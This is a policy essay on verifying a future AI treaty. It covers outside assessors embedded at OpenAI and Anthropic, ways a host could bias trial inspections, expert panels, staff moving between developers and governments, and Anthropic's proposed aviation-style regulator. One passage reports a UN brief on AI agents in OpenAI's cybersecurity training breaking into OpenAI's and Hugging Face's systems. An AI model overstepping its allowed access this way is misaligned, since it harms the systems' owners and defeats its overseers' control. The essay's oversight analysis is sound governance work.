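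On November 16, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Two of them have published terms that can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor and host | Team or length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
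| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records in the first stage | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

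The details about the Apollo team come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

These arrangements are valuable, but OpenAI hasn't yet matched Anthropic's pledge. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although the two organizations intend to broaden it in early 2027. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the program as a whole, but welcomes the choice of assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers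 agree the program falls short.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more broadly that METR is too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, so calling it "no meaningful check" seems too strong. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw access, and a treaty would have to give inspectors a right of access that the company can't revoke.

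These arrangements assess how models behave and how companies manage risk, so none of them is a rehearsal for a treaty inspection. The closest is METR's planned work at OpenAI, in which METR will examine checkpoints and records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior by the model. METR could also learn something useful for a treaty if OpenAI declared the run's compute and let METR compare the figure with the logs, which would take little extra work and be a first step toward a full trial.

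The RAND, Oxford and Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposals for AI verification are based on designs, interviews and estimates, not on results from a trial inspection at an AI data center. A company or government may have held one privately. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still recommended that leading companies begin piloting the two most demanding levels of audit.

### How a host can bias the result

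A host can influence a trial without falsifying anything. Brundage and colleagues write that developers already have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The table lists ways a host could use similar influence in a trial, and a remedy for each.

| What the host could do | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Offer its newest and simplest hall | The host lists every hall above a certain size, and the referee picks one at random |
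| Tidy the records and coach the staff | Only the two contacts know which hall it is until 48 hours before the inspectors arrive |
| Let the contacts reveal the planted discrepancies | The referee plants some without telling them, by altering copies of the records |
| Reject inspectors who might be difficult | The host may object on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and the referee decides |
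| Refuse a check or end it early | The referee publishes each refusal and counts the affected discrepancies as missed |
| Edit the report | The host may correct errors and request redactions, but a neutral reviewer rules on them and the host has no veto |
| Exaggerate costs and leaks because it opposes the treaty | The referee times the work, and only secrets that the attack team recovers count as leaks |

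Some of these risks already exist in the embedded assessments. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which is a good rule for trials too. The observer should also be free to write its own report. VERTIC published an independent account after the British-Norwegian exercises, according to EastWest Institute's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

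Money is another source of bias. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs. In a treaty trial, governments should pay the referee, the inspectors and the attack team, and compensate the host for the computing time it loses at a rate set beforehand.

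A procedure that works at one company may also depend on that company's equipment. If Google hosts the only trial, inspectors may learn to examine Google's chips and logs but struggle at a site that uses Nvidia chips. At least one other developer and an independent cloud company should host the same trial before drafters adopt the procedure.

### Trials between rival countries

The remedies are harder to apply between the United States and China, because each government may share its companies' interest in a particular result. A host in either country might want to show that the other country's inspectors learn too much. Either government could also use a trial to practice evading inspectors. If its inspectors found a weakness in the procedure, they might not report it in case their own side needed to exploit it later.

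The two governments could start with a mock site, as Britain and Norway did, but put it in a third country. Engineers there could train an open-weight model on public data, so a leak would do almost no harm. The Americans would host one round and inspect in the next, so each side would have to follow any rule it had proposed. A mock site would remove the worst mistakes from the procedure, but it can't show how a company behaves when real secrets are at stake.

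The next stage would be a pair of trials at working data centers, one in each country, with the same rules and the same number of planted runs. After both governments had each listed perhaps ten eligible halls, referees from other countries would draw one from each list. The referees would hold both sets of results until both trials were over, so that neither side could withdraw after seeing an embarrassing score. To discourage inspectors from hiding weaknesses, the engineers who concealed the runs would tell the referees every method that worked, and the referees would pass this on to both governments.

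Both governments would have to accept some risk to their companies' secrets before they had a treaty. The visits of 1990 and 1991 suggest that rivals will sometimes accept such a risk. But those visits followed years of talks on chemical weapons, and the United States and China have only just agreed to start a dialogue on AI. For now, the realistic option is a national trial at a developer's site, with foreign observers if the host government will admit them.

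## Serving on technical panels

After a trial inspection, governments usually ask a technical panel to turn the results into the definitions, numbers and procedures a treaty needs. The panel is a group of experts who advise the parties to the treaty but can't bind them. A seat on the panel could give a developer more lasting influence than hosting a trial, because the panel keeps advising after the treaty takes effect.

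### What a panel does

During negotiations, a panel defines terms such as "training run", proposes numbers for the annexes, and judges whether a rule is feasible. Later it advises on amendments and on requests for exemptions.

Governments normally set the questions that a technical panel studies. In 2022, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, adopted terms of reference for a study of how much money the treaty's fund would need. According to IISD, which reports on environmental talks, this allowed the treaty's technical panel to set up a task force and begin preparing for negotiations. A company without a seat on a panel may therefore still try to influence how the panel's questions are worded.

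Some panels report facts and leave the rules to governments, while others recommend rules. For example, a panel might find that counting a certain kind of computing would raise a typical total by 30%, or it might recommend that the treaty count it. An expert with an interest in the outcome can bias either a finding or a recommendation. Findings are easier to check because another expert can repeat the measurement, so governments should mostly ask a panel with industry members for findings and options with their likely effects.

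### The Montreal Protocol's panel

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) is the closest working model for a treaty panel with industry experts. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* allows it to make technical recommendations when governments ask for them, but not to recommend policy or judge national plans.

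The panel has about 18 to 22 members. Individual governments nominate them, and the parties together appoint them for up to four years at a time. Members may work for companies, but they serve as individuals and may not take instructions from an employer or government. Committees of about 20 people do much of the detailed work, and their members should include experts on alternatives to the chemicals under discussion.

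That requirement sets companies' interests against each other. An expert whose company sells a substitute has a reason to challenge an expert whose company still uses the old chemical. This balance would be harder to achieve on an AI panel, because no industry sells a replacement for frontier training.

Every year, TEAP's members disclose relevant jobs, consultancies, shares, patents and research grants, as well as who pays for their work on the panel. They have 30 days to report any material change. The secretariat publishes the signed declarations on its *TEAP Members* page. In one of them, a co-chair of the committee on methyl bromide, a pesticide, discloses that she has worked with users of the pesticide.

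Members may leave commercially confidential information out of a declaration, but they must then not take part in related discussions or decisions. Under the same rule, an engineer who wouldn't say whether an employer's next model relied on reinforcement learning would miss the discussion of how to count that kind of training. This is strict but sensible, and a panel could still ask the engineer questions. The rules are weaker on future jobs, since they count a pending application as an interest but not the hope of applying.

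If a panel member refuses to step aside from a topic, three-quarters of the other members must agree to exclude that person. On a panel of 20, that means 15 of the other 19, so five allies could block the exclusion. Dismissing a member altogether takes only two-thirds of the panel. An AI treaty should let people outside the panel decide on exclusions, especially if several members work for frontier developers.

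*Exemption requests.* Governments can exempt a use from a ban if it has no workable alternative, and the users often know best whether one exists. In an encouraging early case, experts from the fire-protection industry served on the committee that assessed halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers. In 1993, governments agreed that developed countries needed no exemptions to produce new halons in 1994.

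Methyl bromide, which farmers used to fumigate soil, was harder. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 except for critical uses. A use qualified only if it had no technically and economically feasible alternative and its loss threatened significant market disruption. Governments requested these exemptions, often with evidence from growers, and the panel's methyl bromide committee assessed the requests.

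The parties couldn't agree on the exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one the following March. They then allowed the United States to use 8,942 tonnes in 2005, or 35% of its 1991 level. This was more than the treaty's limit on production and imports just before the ban, which had been 30%. The parties held new production to 30% and left the rest to come from stocks.

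This doesn't show that industry experts biased the advice, because governments bargained over the final amounts. But the committee had to judge claims about costs and failed alternatives using evidence from people who wanted the exemption. Repeated reviews helped, and by 2016 the American exemption was down to about 235 tonnes. An AI treaty could similarly make each exemption expire after a year unless the applicant proved its case again.

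### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy. The panel's work excludes military AI. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied to join. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

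Five of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI work for large companies, namely Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, according to its *Panel Members* page. The page lists no employees of OpenAI or Anthropic. Executives have a more direct voice on a separate commission convened by the UN's telecommunications agency. Common Dreams reported that the commission's members include Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it. Salesforce's chief scientist also sits on the scientific panel, so it matters that governments don't confuse the two bodies.

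Members of the scientific panel have to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel's July report included no individual declarations. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommended publication, a similar committee and rules for excluding members from particular topics. (Dignum served on the UN body that proposed creating the panel.)

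The missing procedures date from the panel's founding, when governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Funding is another concern. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel names its donors, but Tucker and colleagues noted that it had not published the amounts or conditions of their funding.

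The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) completed its preliminary report about three months after it first met. The report describes its contents as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Readers therefore can't tell which members disagreed about what, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's job. Adopting TEAP's rule that reports must reflect minority views would be an easy improvement.

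The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also relies on companies for evidence. Its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined how AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. It drew on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a technical problem with the model. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does say that the incident revealed neglected cybersecurity basics, but its "more insidious and grave concern" is how companies train agents. The difference would matter to a drafter, because a diagnosis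 of failed corporate oversight points toward liability, while a diagnosis of flawed training points toward limits on training.

The panel's latest output, a brief on helping countries build AI capacity, finds that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* listed it on November 20.

The panel would be an awkward choice to advise on a treaty led by the United States and China. China voted to appoint the panel's members, but the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). An American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, Inquirer reported. Ukraine, which abstained, was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital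 Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report also assesses evidence without setting rules. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An advisory panel comments on the content. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate its members, according to the UK government's list of members.

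Companies have no seats of their own on the advisory panel, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among those that commented on the first full report in 2025. This is a reasonable role for developers because their staff can correct mistakes while the chair and writers decide what to change. The process would work better if the writers published each company's comments and their own replies to them.

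The second edition came out in February 2026. That month, Bengio said one change since the first edition was the rapid rise of AI agents that work for long periods with less human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

Britain has published principles and procedures for the advisory panel. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) accepts that each of the chair's roles may be properly governed on its own, but asks who checks how they fit together. In 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award £720,000 without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. Its first stated reason was his position as chair. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a research program that funds a project he leads.

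Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Agreement among the three bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if different people led them. Still, these roles don't give him a developer's interest in weak rules, and few people are better qualified.

### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest parallel to a technical annex, because it turns broad duties in the AI Act into specific steps. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on the drafts.

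Company staff held none of the 13 positions, but the chairs met model providers in separate workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the providers privileged access. The chairs had good reason to consult the companies that would have to follow the code. Publishing a full record of each workshop would have let others check whether the companies gave accurate advice.

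The chairs released three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared that July. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that providers should assess. The third moved it to a list of risks for them to consider, and several members of the European Parliament objected that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. Authors' and artists' groups objected to the copyright provisions. The final code requires independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator.

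Some of the changes suited companies, which had complained that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. This doesn't prove that the workshops caused the changes. Meta still refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

### Should reinforcement learning count?

Suppose a treaty panel has to advise how much of reinforcement learning counts toward a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Everyone on the panel agrees to count the training step, but they disagree about the computing the model uses to write its attempts at each task. (The example leaves out grading.)

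The model has 400 billion active parameters, and its pre-training took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It writes attempts totaling 30 trillion tokens, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. At the usual two operations per parameter for each token written, and six for each token used in training, the totals are:

Writing the attempts: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Training on the best tenth: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

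The total is about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP without the attempts, which is below the threshold, and 1.11 × 10^26 with them, which is above it. If the developer had trained the model on every attempt, the total would have exceeded the threshold under either rule. The choice of rule therefore depends partly on how many attempts developers usually discard, which a developer's expert could tell the panel.

That expert could also mislead the panel without lying. An expert whose employer discards most attempts might stress the true point that writing them doesn't change the model's weights. An expert from a company that discards few might favor counting them because the rule would burden a rival more. Either could describe an unusual run as typical, or exaggerate how hard it is to separate attempts from answers to users.

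The panel could ask at least three developers to fill in the same form for a completed run, giving the number of tokens generated, the share used for training and the chip-hours for each step. The developers should answer separately so that they can't agree on a convenient figure. A university team could do a smaller run on an open-weight model to test whether the steps can be told apart in ordinary logs.

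The panel could also check a developer's claims against its cloud records. On chips like Nvidia's H100, writing the attempts would take about 33 million chip-hours at 20% utilization, and the training would take about 5 million at 40%. A claim that the attempts were a minor cost would be hard to reconcile with the developer's cloud bills.

The panel should also report how a developer could get around each rule. If attempts don't count, a developer can write more of them and train on a smaller, better selection, which could improve the model while adding little to its official total. This is a strong reason to count attempts, but governments should decide, because counting them would also bring more companies under the treaty.

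### Choosing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No vote for company staff | Stops companies from deciding the outcome | Staff can still shape the draft, especially if the panel works by consensus |
| Published disclosure | Shows who would gain from the advice | Leaves the interest in place and may miss hopes of a future job |
| Experts from rival firms and countries | Gives someone a reason to challenge advice that favors one firm or country | Rivals may all want a higher threshold or more secrecy |
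| Published dissents | Lets governments see what the majority rejected | Experts who depend on the industry for work may keep quiet |
| Right to demand data | Lets the panel test what it hears | Needs secure handling, and a company may choose its records selectively |

The right to demand data would be the most valuable of these for AI, because even a panel with no company employees can depend on companies for its facts. The UN panel's founding resolution doesn't give it this right. A treaty could require governments to obtain records from their companies at the panel's request, with the same secure rooms and neutral reviewers that inspectors would use.

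Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and should be routine. The parties to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, have a procedure for handling such conflicts in expert groups, and they revised its disclosure form in 2024 (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts of interest in expert groups*, 2024).

Company engineers can be useful to a technical panel without being full members. ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, lets industry and other interest groups send observers to its committees. The observers don't file separate declarations of interest because everyone at the meeting knows whom they represent. This arrangement is more realistic than expecting engineers to set aside their employers' interests.

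An AI panel could invite engineers from several developers to present evidence and answer questions, then draft its advice without them. Its permanent members would need enough technical skill to recognize a bad answer, which probably means hiring some former company staff and paying them well. Before sending its advice to governments, the panel could give the developers two weeks to point out unworkable wording in the draft, then publish their comments with its replies.

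## Staff movement between developers and governments

A treaty panel that wanted former company engineers would have to recruit from the small group of people who already move between AI developers and governments. These moves are usually legal, and governments rely on them to get staff who understand large training runs. But an official who helps write a counting rule may work for a company bound by it a year later, so drafters have to decide how far to restrict such moves.

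### Why each side hires from the other

Few employers other than frontier developers can give people experience training the largest models. People with that experience know which logs a training run produces and which excuses for gaps in them are implausible. Governments want such people to test models, advise delegations and eventually carry out inspections, but struggle to afford them. Most US civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, while developers often pay senior researchers several times that, much of it in shares.

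Developers hire officials partly for what they know, such as how export controls work or how a delegation gets its position approved, and partly for whom they know. Outsiders usually can't tell which mattered more in a particular case. The difference matters because knowing the rules helps a company comply with them, whereas private access to a negotiator gives it an advantage over everyone without that access.

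### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute recruited two of its technical leaders from developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had done research at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser.

In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, its head of AI safety. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, left in early 2025 and then joined Anthropic.

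The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Fall resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who heads CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director.

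The center still had no permanent director in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that month that the center had stopped publishing its research and had a new name that included "Super Intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each specialist cost $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. An American delegation that needed independent technical advice would therefore have few people inside the government to ask.

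### The White House and former ministers

Several White House AI advisers came from venture capital. David Sacks, an investor, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group opposed to corporate influence on government. He then moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced he would leave at the end of June. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported that he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy.

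Others have moved from the White House to developers. Dean Ball, a former senior policy adviser in its science office, announced in June that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In February, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell to its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Liddell was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term and had previously been an executive at Microsoft and General Motors.

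In October 2026 Trump named four serving officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. They are the intelligence director Jay Clayton, the Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and the personnel director Scott Kupor, who came from Andreessen Horowitz. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority or budget, and that Ferguson is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

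Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became a part-time adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. While in office, he hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and founded what became the AI Security Institute. Britain's appointments watchdog advised him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, announced in December 2025 that he was joining OpenAI to work on its partnerships with governments.

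None of these moves is evidence of misconduct.

### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force brings company staff into government on a larger scale. The Office of Personnel Management, which Kupor runs, announced it in December 2025 and aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one or two years. An earlier hiring drive under President Biden hired around 250 people in its first year.

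According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* (2026), about thirty companies have agreed to help the program, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. They can provide training and mentors, nominate their own employees, and promise to consider fellows for jobs afterward. Most of the program's engineering managers will probably come from these companies.

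The fellows are full-time federal employees under the usual conflict-of-interest rules, so a company's nominees have to resign or take unpaid leave. The program expects them to keep their unvested shares, subject to case-by-case review. This makes it easier to recruit experienced managers, who have the most shares to lose, but leaves fellows with a financial interest in the company they may return to.

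The Tech Force is mainly for modernizing the government's computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that it also evaluate and monitor AI, which would be much closer to treaty work. Security clearances would slow both kinds of work, since they typically take two to six months or more. A government that expects to negotiate next year should start clearing its technical advisers now.

### How many people have moved

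There is no full count of moves in both directions. The closest is Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which lists more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who later joined the AI industry. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that, in August 2026, there were 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

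Some of the former officials hired by AI developers know subjects that a treaty would cover. OpenAI hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz from the office that subsidized American chip factories, and Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra from the National Security Council.

The group compiled its list by searching for people at AI companies, so the list can't show what share of senior officials went into AI. It covers only moves from one administration into industry, and it counts investors, lobby groups and consultants as "industry". The group also wants a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of top posts, which affects how it interprets the entries but doesn't make them wrong.

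Lobbying records wouldn't fill the gap. Large corporations have far more policy staff than lobbyists, and most policy staff don't appear in the records because they don't regularly speak to officials.

### How movement could affect a treaty

People who trained at the same few companies may share assumptions without noticing. A delegation of former employees of AI developers might assume that abandoned experiments don't count toward training compute, without asking who benefits from excluding them. Such assumptions can also persist after the people who brought them leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Ryan Baasch, an economic official, as carrying on the work of Sacks and Krishnan as they left. Governments could reduce this risk by also hiring from universities, chipmakers and cloud companies.

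An official's hope of later working for a developer is harder to detect. The official might be lenient with a possible employer, or strict in order to demonstrate technical skill. Officials also have an incentive to write complicated rules, because companies will pay more for someone who understands them. A technical annex would give them many opportunities to do this.

Leaked negotiating positions could do damage quickly. Suppose a delegation proposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP but would settle for 10^25. A developer that learned this from a former delegate could campaign against any cap below 10^25, and a rival government that heard it would hold out for that figure. The information loses most of its value once the parties agree on a number, so a temporary restriction can prevent most of the harm.

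Retained equity is the easiest interest to measure. If a delegate kept $2 million in a developer's shares and a looser threshold in the agreement raised their value by 5%, the delegate would gain $100,000, more than half of a $190,000 annual civil service salary.

Sacks's case shows how contentious such moves can become. He sold some technology holdings, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). The White House gave him ethics waivers, which are meant to explain why hiring an industry insider serves the public interest. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers".

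Sacks was a special government employee, a category meant for temporary work. Senator Warren's office (2025) explained that such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 365 and may take private pay for time they spend on government work. The Revolving Door Project objects that he stayed in the post well over 130 days after his appointment, but the limit applies to days worked, so this doesn't by itself show that he broke it.

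### What studies of other fields found

Research on other agencies has produced mixed results. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyers later joined firms that defended clients against the commission, which suggests that they had used the cases to demonstrate their skill. In some subgroups, however, there were signs that enforcement was weaker when lawyers later joined such firms.

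Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other firms they might have wanted to join. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

These findings may be compatible. A trial lawyer argues in front of judges and opposing lawyers, so future employers can see good work. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that few people check. If that explains the difference, the riskiest treaty jobs would be those with a lot of discretion and little scrutiny, such as ruling on exemptions, and publishing the reasons for each ruling would reduce the risk.

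Other studies examine what the hiring firm gets. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and found that their revenue fell by about 24% when that senator left office. The lobbyists' skills had presumably not changed, so clients had been paying for the connection.

In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one person with experience in a federal agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio see this as evidence that the hires brought useful knowledge. But the firms' simpler contracts were also more likely to be renegotiated at higher cost, and special knowledge seems a weaker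 explanation for that.

In one proven case of corruption, Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, approved an inflated Boeing contract to improve her chances of a job at the company, and went to prison for nine months. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) recount her case in *Leave the Door Open* but argue against treating all moves alike. They studied 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies and found that the pattern of moves varied with the agency, the official's seniority, the industry and the time between jobs. They propose varying restrictions on moves by the same factors.

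None of these studies covers treaty negotiators, and diplomacy may differ from contracts or patents. Still, they give drafters reason to restrict particular conflicts of interest before considering a general ban on staff moves between developers and governments.

### Rules and what they cost

| Rule | Main risk it reduces | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on advising others about the negotiation | Leaked positions | Low, since former officials can still work on other subjects |
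| Temporary ban on joining any developer | Hopes of a later job | High, since engineers may refuse the government post in the first place |
| Recusal, or stepping aside from certain decisions | Retained equity and loyalty to a past employer | The team loses people on the topics they know best |
| Divestment, or selling the shares | Retained equity | Deters people whose shares they can't yet sell |
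| Limited tenure | An inspectorate whose methods and assumptions never change | Experienced staff leave on a fixed schedule |

Under US law, an official who took part in a treaty negotiation may not use certain confidential information from it to advise anyone else about it for one year after leaving government. But the law defines a treaty as an agreement that needs the Senate's consent, so the rule might not apply if a president made an AI agreement with China on his own authority. The government should therefore put the same restriction in its delegates' contracts.

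A ban on joining any developer would cost departing staff much more. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a developer but only $200,000 elsewhere would give up $1.6 million over two years. The government could instead pay people to wait. Paying five departing specialists $200,000 each for a year would cost $1 million, a tenth of the American testing center's budget. Eliet-Doillet, who studies venture capital firms that hire former officials, warns that broad bans could also cut young firms off from expertise they often lack.

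*Recusal.* Before taking office in 2025, Michael agreed to stay out of matters that would affect his financial interest in a long list of companies, including the AI search firm Perplexity, unless he received a waiver. If certain companies let him receive shares early, he would also avoid specific matters involving them, such as contracts, for two years. That second commitment might not cover a treaty threshold, because a threshold affects a whole industry. Michael also deals directly with frontier developers for the Pentagon, and told a podcast that he was "not biased" and wanted them all on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026).

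Recusal causes little disruption if only a few people need it. But if four of a delegation's six compute specialists held shares in developers, recusal would leave only two to work on the compute threshold. Divestment would let all six work on it, if they could sell their shares. Employees of private companies often can't, so a government could ask the developer to buy back the shares at a price set by an independent valuer before the employees join the delegation.

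Verification bodies also have to decide how long inspectors should stay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons generally limits its professional staff to seven years. If everyone stayed the full term, about one-seventh would leave each year, so an inspectorate of 200 would need roughly 29 recruits a year. If training took a year, the inspectorate would always have about 29 people who weren't ready to inspect alone.

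Inspectors' technical knowledge of AI may go out of date within seven years without further training, so regular turnover has some benefit. Their skill at questioning site managers and spotting staged logs lasts much longer, and an agency could keep some of its best inspectors on as trainers. Fixed terms also mean that every inspector will need another job, and frontier developers will be obvious employers. A one-year ban on joining any company they had inspected would reduce this conflict of interest while still letting them join other developers. Their secrecy agreements would still apply after the ban ended.

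Eckstein and colleagues also want agencies to collect data on where their former employees go. An AI inspectorate could publish this data every year, along with the companies each person had inspected. Researchers could then test whether inspectors had been easier on their future employers.

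## What the companies have asked governments to do

Developers can also influence an agreement by stating publicly what rules they want. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published plans for governing frontier AI. They mostly asked for American laws or an American testing body. They usually presented an agreement with China as a later step and described it in less detail, so a treaty drafter has to work out which records the companies would be agreeing to hand over.

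### Anthropic's aviation-style regulator

Until this year, Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules. Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

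Amodei would model the rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be officials, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favoritism.

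Anthropic published a legislative framework to go with the essay. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days, publish a risk report at least every six months, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length would nearly triple in the six months between risk reports.

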